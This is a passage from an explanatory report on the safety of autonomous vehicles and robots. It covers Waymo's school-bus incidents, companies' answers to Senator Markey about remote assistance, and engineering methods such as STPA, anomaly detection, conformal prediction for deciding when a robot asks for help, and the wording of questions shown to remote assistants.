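Most of the incidents came after the repair, but this is weaker evidence that the repair failed than it seems, because the period after it was much longer. About 9 weeks passed between the faulty release and the end of the repair, and roughly 36 school weeks between then and November 2026. At a constant rate, about 80% of incidents would fall after the repair, so a bare majority could mean that the rate had fallen. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's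 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The later incidents do show that the repair did not solve the whole problem.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is somewhat encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and an incident leads to a citation only if someone records it and reports it to the police. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes the Austin incident on 25 March, so either Waymo is counting from a later date or that incident brought no citation.

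Published accounts attribute only one of these incidents, on 12 January, to an assistant's answer. Assistants may have contributed to others, but too little information is public to tell.

### What companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office presented the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles needed help.

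Waymo said it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. No other company in the inquiry used assistants overseas.

These staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on the number of requests. If each request takes half a minute, 70 assistants working without pause can answer about 1.4 million a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so requests could come as often as once every 3 miles, or hundreds of times less often. Without the actual number of requests, one known wrong answer is almost no help in estimating the assistants' error rate.

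The companies also reported how long information takes to travel between a vehicle and an assistant.

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US assistants | 150 | not given |
| Waymo, overseas assistants | 250 | not given |
| Nuro | 200 | not given |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | not given |
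| Zoox | not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | not given | not given |

Markey's report treats these differences as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, so the research may apply to Tesla. But the report acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance. A half-second delay matters little when a stopped car is waiting for an answer about a stopped bus.

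### Advice that a car can reject

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said more cautiously that its system *can* reject suggestions. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so.

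Markey's office argued that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances. It does, although they probably hold for some kinds of bad advice. If an assistant suggests a path through a parked van, the car's sensors detect the van and the software can reject the path. In Austin, the assistant supplied a fact that the car had requested because its software could not determine it with confidence. The road past the bus may well have been clear at that moment, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing. To reject the answer, the software would have had to weigh its own evidence that the signals were active. It is not known whether it did this and still proceeded, or treated the "No" as final.

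Aurora told Markey that its assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks, and that it restricts phones and unrelated conversation in the workspace. It also said it records every session and investigates assistants' errors. But when Markey asked for any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part, Aurora only repeated that its assistants give advice and do not drive. The Austin incident is a good reason not to accept that answer, since the assistant there didn't drive either.

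### The case for remote assistance

The best argument for remote assistance is that a person can often recognise something the software can't, such as an unusual road closure, which is Aurora's example. Suppose a Waymo car meets a school bus parked with its lights off and estimates a 10% probability that the signals are active. On the earlier figures, it should not pass the bus on its own judgement, and it could wait there for hours. One "No" from a fallible assistant lowers the probability to 0.6%, which is low enough for the car to go. Assistants can also help after a crash, as one did in Santa Monica by calling the emergency services.

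Successful answers like these rarely make the news, so the public record is biased towards failures. The companies could correct this by publishing how often assistants answer and how often they are wrong. Remote assistance has limits even when the answers are good, as the queues during the San Francisco blackout showed. But without it, a car would have to rely on its own estimate or stay put in every doubtful case.

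Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce legislation on where remote assistants work, how fast their connections are, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. The Austin assistant worked in the United States, normally had a fast connection and probably had a US licence, so the first three requirements might not have prevented the wrong answer. Reporting could reveal how often assistants give wrong answers and which questions lead to them, though it would not have prevented this one.

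## Methods for preventing and catching these faults

Engineers can find some unsafe decisions by analyzing a machine's design before it goes into service. Others appear only while the machine is running, so the machine or the people supervising it have to catch them. Most methods for either task also cause some unnecessary stops or questions.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), applies to road vehicles that behave dangerously even when they work as built. It aims to prevent unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts. The Swedish edition of ISO 21448, *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten* (2022), includes in its scope remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions and create a hazard. A robotaxi company that follows the standard therefore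 has to analyse the questions its cars send to remote staff, as well as its driving software.

The standard sorts scenarios into four groups by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. The delivery robot at the kerb can illustrate all four.

| | Robot behaves safely | Robot behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the scenario | green pedestrian light, empty road | a parked van hides part of the road |
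| Engineers do not know the scenario | a parade fills the street, and the robot waits | the ramp on the far kerb is missing |

Engineers can deal with known dangers by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain, but they have to search for unknown ones. Once somebody discovers the missing ramp, for example, the designers can fix the problem.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the process. Engineers specify the system, identify its dangerous behaviours and set a limit on the risk that may remain. They then look for weaknesses in the design and for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances in which a weakness causes dangerous behaviour. If the design needs changes, they make them and start again. Otherwise they test the known scenarios, search for unknown ones and monitor the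 vehicles after release.

Simulation can speed up the search for dangerous situations. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that turns conditions such as a blocked view, clutter or a narrow passage into simulated layouts. If a robot's navigation software breaks a safety limit in one of them, the layout counts as a newly found danger. Simulation can cover far more layouts than physical tests, but only combinations of the objects and movements that the simulator includes.

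Road testing can reveal things nobody thought to simulate, but it requires very long distances. By the formula used earlier for Cruise's cars, test cars have to drive about 30 million miles without a dangerous event to show with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once per 10 million miles. For a limit of one per 100 million miles, they have to drive about 300 million. Betschinske and colleagues examined proposals for reducing the distance and found that all of them had gaps and none could fully replace road testing.

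Under the standard, manufacturers also decide how much risk is acceptable. In one of its examples, an automatic braking system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This limit is fairly cautious, since most needless braking causes no crash, but many dangerous behaviours have no such obvious comparison. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, warn that following safety standards does not guarantee that a vehicle avoids unreasonable risk.

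### From an unsafe action to its causes

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts using STPA start by listing the commands that a machine's controller can give, such as "resume driving after a collision" in a robotaxi like Cruise's. They then work out when each command would be dangerous.

The analysts begin with the loss they want to prevent, here an injury, and the hazard that could cause it, which is the car moving while a person is under or touching it. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback in the system. The driving software commands the motor and brakes and receives data from the cameras, lidar and wheel sensors. A remote assistant can advise the software but sees only what the car transmits.

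Next, they consider four ways in which the command could be unsafe.

| How the command can be unsafe | "Resume driving after a collision" |
|---|---|
| the software gives it when it is dangerous | the car moves with a person underneath |
| the software fails to give it when it is needed | the car stays on tram tracks as a tram approaches |
| the timing or order is wrong | the car moves before the assistant has answered |
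| it ends too soon or lasts too long | the car keeps pulling over although something is resisting a wheel |

The tram example shows why "never move after a collision" would be a poor rule. For each unsafe command, the analysts finally look for possible causes and write a requirement to deal with each one. For a car that moves with a person underneath, the list might include these:

| Possible cause | Requirement |
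|---|---|
| the software places the person beside the car | if a pedestrian disappears from tracking near the car, assume they may be underneath |
| no sensor covers the space under the car | add a sensor, or have someone look before the car moves |
| a camera shows the person's legs, but the software ignores them | anything detected against the bodywork prevents movement, even if the software can't classify it |
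| the assistant says "clear" about the lane, not the space under the car | ask specifically about the pedestrian |
| someone sends the command by accident | require a separate confirmation |

The first three causes match what happened in San Francisco, and an accidental command set off the drone boat that capsized its towboat. The analysts could have reached these requirements without imagining that a hit-and-run driver would throw a pedestrian into the next lane, because the car must not move with a person underneath it, however the person got there.

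This example benefits from hindsight. A team that leaves the remote assistant out of its diagram will miss every fault that involves the assistant. STPA does not estimate probabilities, so it can produce hundreds of possible causes without showing which are most urgent. A requirement such as "assume they may be underneath" helps only if the software can reliably detect that a pedestrian has disappeared.

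### Detecting an unfamiliar state

A machine can respond sensibly to an unforeseen situation if it at least detects that something is unusual. One way to detect this is to train a program on normal operation and raise an alarm when new readings differ too much from the program's predictions.

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect abnormal readings in a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. A neural network learned from simulated runs how the robot's joint and motion readings normally behave, including how much each one varies. On the real robot, the network scored the improbability of the current readings 50 times a second. The researchers recorded three normal one-minute runs to set the alarm limits. An alarm went off if any single reading scored far above its highest score in those runs, or if the average score across all readings did. The robot could then stop or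 let itself fall in a controlled way.

With an added check for readings outside their normal range, the system caught 56 of 63 abnormal runs, which included pushes, collisions, extra loads and failed motors. Three older methods caught 16 to 18. The system gave a false alarm in 1 of 15 normal runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. Each normal run lasted at most ten minutes, so the false alarm occurred in no more than two and a half hours of normal operation.

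The detector monitors the robot's own body, so it could register that a foot had dropped into a trench, but not that there was a trench ahead. A similar program could monitor camera images, but no such detector can catch a danger that looks normal. For example, the flight plan that shut down the UK's system contained only ordinary waypoint codes.

Tests can also overstate how well these detectors work. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one design change appeared to help about ten times as much in a preliminary test as in a stricter one. It also warns that false alarms can lead operators to ignore alerts.

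### Calculating when to ask for help

Engineers often choose alarm limits by judgement. *Conformal prediction* instead calculates a limit from past cases and guarantees how often the limit will fail, if new cases resemble the old ones.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its alarm limit at the highest alarm score reached in any of 19 successful robot runs. If the next successful run is like the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the limit and causing a false alarm. This does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures.

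Ren, Dixit and colleagues applied the same principle to a robot's decision about whether to ask a person for help in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). Their method, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan the robot's actions. Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model proposes several actions, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each.

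To calibrate the method, people mark the correct option in N past cases. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly. The researchers sort the scores from lowest to highest. If they accept a failure rate of ε, they take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q. With 400 cases and ε = 15%, that is the 341st score. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. The guarantee is

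P(the correct option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε.

If only one option remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person to choose among those left. If q is 0.8, for example, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2. It therefore asks when its confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.30 for the metal one, but goes ahead with the plastic bowl when the values are 0.90 and 0.05.

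The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. A model that was often confidently wrong in the past cases gets a high q, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues had to treat each whole sequence as one case, because a robot's earlier actions affect what it meets later. They scored each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step.

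In kitchen trials with a target of 85%, the robot reached the right plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help in 67% of trials. It also completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and not whether its arm can perform it.

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so a robotaxi could meet a 95% guarantee and still make the wrong decision at every stopped school bus, as long as such buses made up less than 5% of its cases. The guarantee also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly. If a robot with a 95% guarantee asks for help in 60% of cases and people answer 5% of those questions wrongly, their errors could affect another 3% of cases, so the guaranteed success rate falls to 92%.

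### Fewer questions, and more useful ones

Later work has reduced how often robots need to ask for help. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) used a small language model to plan tasks in a simulated grid, with six possible actions at each step and a target of 95%. Before training for the task, the model could not rule out any of the six actions, so it asked for help at every step, which satisfied the guarantee but made the robot useless. Ordinary training reduced requests to 12.7% of steps, and training that also penalised keeping extra options reduced them to 9.7%. With either kind of training, the planner was right in 98.7% of missions, though about half the missions still needed at least one question.

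Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, gave a robot arm two ways to get help. The robot predicted the results of several possible movements, and a language model compared these predictions with the user's instruction. The list of options always included "none of the above". If several options remained, the robot asked what the user wanted. If only "none of the above" remained, it asked a person to take over and demonstrate the movement.

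This distinction matches two of the faults. Several remaining options suggest that the robot's information is incomplete, and a person may be able to supply what is missing with one answer. If none of the robot's actions will work, the situation is unforeseen, and answering a question about the user's wishes won't help.

When the robot was placing a cup, people had to intervene in about 6% of steps, compared with 10% and 16% with two older methods. The best-scoring method reached the 85% target, while some others asked for help in almost every case. But there were only 40 test cases, so if 34 were right, the real rate could be between about 70% and 94%.

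A machine can also reason for longer before it interrupts anyone. *CovNav* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot searching for an object should switch from a quick answer to slower reasoning. The slower reasoning takes computing time, which is usually easier to spare than a person's attention.

### When new cases differ from old ones

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that swapping a new case with any of the calibration cases would not change the probability of the data. This assumption can easily fail once a robot is in use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the surroundings and in operators' behaviour, worn parts, and drifting sensors as reasons why the guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment.

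How much reliability a system loses outside the conditions it was calibrated in varies a great deal. Wang and colleagues calibrated their planner in one simulated world and tested it in another, with different objects and a smaller grid. It was still right in 98.1% of 80 missions. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, coverage fell to between 22% and 25% on a different group of patients, against a target of 90%.

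Detecting a change in the data is not enough to predict the damage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that standard tests detected a change in all eight tasks it compared, but their results had almost no relation to how far coverage fell. Coverage is how often the correct option is among those the machine keeps. A more direct check is to measure it on recent decisions, which is possible only if someone can establish the correct option afterwards.

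Adding altered examples to the calibration data can improve programs that predict when a robot will fail at a task. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added examples with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. On one real robot controller, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over nine alarm settings. That was still below the 0.73 that predicting failure every time would have scored.

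That comparison is somewhat unfair, because about 58% of the runs failed and the F1 score doesn't count successful runs that were correctly left alone. Raising an alarm on every run therefore scores well. On a second controller, the improved detector scored 0.81, against 0.77 for constant alarms. The results still show that a detector can improve a lot and remain too unreliable to depend on.

Conformal prediction is poorly suited to unforeseen situations, because they may resemble nothing in the calibration data. The machine may still ask for help in such situations, but the method does not guarantee that it will.

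### Making terms match

An ordinary program stores a thruster impulse of 1.00 as a number without a unit. A *unit-carrying data type* stores it as 1.00 pound-force seconds, so the program can convert it to 4.45 newton-seconds before combining it with metric figures, or block the calculation. Microsoft's programming language F# has such types built in, and many other languages have add-ons for them. These types protect data inside a program, but Mars Climate Orbiter's figures travelled between programs in a file, so the file would have had to state the unit as well.

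A *unique identifier* refers to only one thing. Adding the country to each waypoint code would have distinguished the DVL in North Dakota from the one in France. The Vincennes's combat system already had an unchanging internal number for the airliner, and displaying it could have prevented the confusion over 4474. But a long identifier is hard to read aloud in an emergency, and two ships can still give the same aircraft different identifiers.

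Plausibility checks compare a value with other information the machine has, such as the order of events or an independent measurement. Sekar and Nezamoddini note that a safety check works only if its terms mean what the designer intended. A rule that keeps the delivery robot on the pavement unless "signal" is green fails if "signal" means the cars' light. A check may also flag a change without identifying its cause. If a supplier's reported capacity suddenly falls, its factory may have slowed down or "capacity" may have changed meaning.

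Shared vocabularies are meant to settle meanings in advance. IEEE 1872, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2015, defines general robotics terms such as "robot", "robotic system", "position" and "orientation". It states the definitions and the relations between them in formal logic, so software can use them too. This helps when two companies' robots exchange position data, but "authorised" in a glove order and "active" for a school bus's signals are not general robotics terms, so companies have to agree on such words separately.

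| Method | Mismatch it can prevent or catch | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| unit-carrying data types | pound-force seconds read as newton-seconds | that the unit on the label is the right one |
| unique identifiers | one code for two waypoints | that the identifier is on the right object |
| plausibility checks | a route that leaves UK airspace before entering it | that a believable value is true |
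| shared vocabulary | two definitions of "position" | that each program follows the definition |

These four methods complement each other, but even together they do not guarantee that two systems interpret a message the same way. Testing words on shared events, as in the experiments with AI agents, can reveal differences in use that are not visible in written definitions. Sekar and Nezamoddini propose a tougher test for companies whose software is already connected, in which testers change the meaning of a term without warning and measure how long the system takes to detect and repair the error. The repair is useful only if the system finishes it before anyone acts on a plan based on the wrong data.

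### Questions and displays for operators

Good displays show the machine's state and the evidence for it. Simple examples are Airbus's four-digit display of descent rate and Admiral Crowe's proposal to label aircraft tracks "ascending" or "descending".

For a remote assistant, the state includes what the car will do with the answer. The question to the Austin assistant could have appeared beside live video, with the bus outlined:

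*Are the stop arms on the outlined bus extended? If you answer "folded in", the car will drive past.*

The assistant could choose "extended", "folded in" or "cannot tell". This wording covers one visible fact and identifies the right vehicle. Trials with working assistants could show whether it needs changes.

The assistant may need to see the machine's own estimate to understand the question, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that seeing it could also sway the answer. One compromise is to collect the assistant's answer first and reveal the machine's estimate only if the two disagree. The assistant can then look again while the car stays where it is.

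A "cannot tell" option can make the other answers much more reliable. In the earlier Austin example, where assistants were wrong 5% of the time, one "No" still left a 32% probability that the signals were active. Suppose nine-tenths of the wrong answers were guesses about unclear pictures, and such guesses are right half the time. If assistants choose "cannot tell" for those pictures instead, the probability after a "No" falls to about 5%. However, 9% of questions then get no useful answer, and the car has to keep waiting.

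In that example, the car should pass only if the probability is below 2%, so one "No" is still not enough. A second, independent "No" would bring it below 0.1%. An irreversible action, such as driving over the place where a pedestrian disappeared, should get this kind of confirmation. As with backup sensors, the second assistant should not share the first one's errors, so it should use a different camera view if possible and should not see the first answer.

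The wording of a question can also help. After a collision, "Where is the pedestrian now?" is safer than "Is the way clear?" because the assistant has to find the person before answering, and the car stays still if the assistant cannot find them.

A stopped car usually has time to wait for confirmation, but Rueß and Burton point out that an emergency braking system has to act faster than a person can respond. In such cases, the designers have to choose the safe action in advance.

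### The cost of stopping and asking too often

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. The humanoid robot's detector caught 89% of abnormal runs and gave a false alarm in 6.7% of normal ones. If 1 run in 1,000 is abnormal, the detector gives about 75 false alarms for every real one. In simulation, Munn and colleagues limited false alarms to 0.5% of runs, and the detector caught roughly 72% of the abnormal ones. At the same 1-in-1,000 rate, it would still give about seven false alarms for every real one, and it would miss more problems than at the higher false-alarm rate.

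Making a machine more cautious can make a fleet less safe. An operator who has just dismissed dozens of false alarms is likely to examine the next alarm less carefully. Needless stops can cause rear-end collisions, and needless questions to operators delay help for cars that need it, as the queues during the San Francisco blackout showed.

Designers can reduce this problem by matching the machine's response to the strength of the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an injury counts as 50,000 units of harm, and that slowing down counts as 0.1 units and prevents half of such injuries. Slowing down is then worthwhile if the probability of an injury is above 1 in 250,000. A one-minute stop that counts as 1 unit and prevents the injury altogether is better than continuing at full speed if the probability is above 1 in 50,000. If stopping would block a street and count as 10 units, that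 threshold rises to 1 in 5,000.

A car can therefore slow down for many things that turn out to be harmless, stop for fewer of them, and ask a person for help only when the answer could change what the car does. Slowing down, as Waymo's cars now do for possible construction zones, may also give the sensors time to collect enough data for the car to decide without help.
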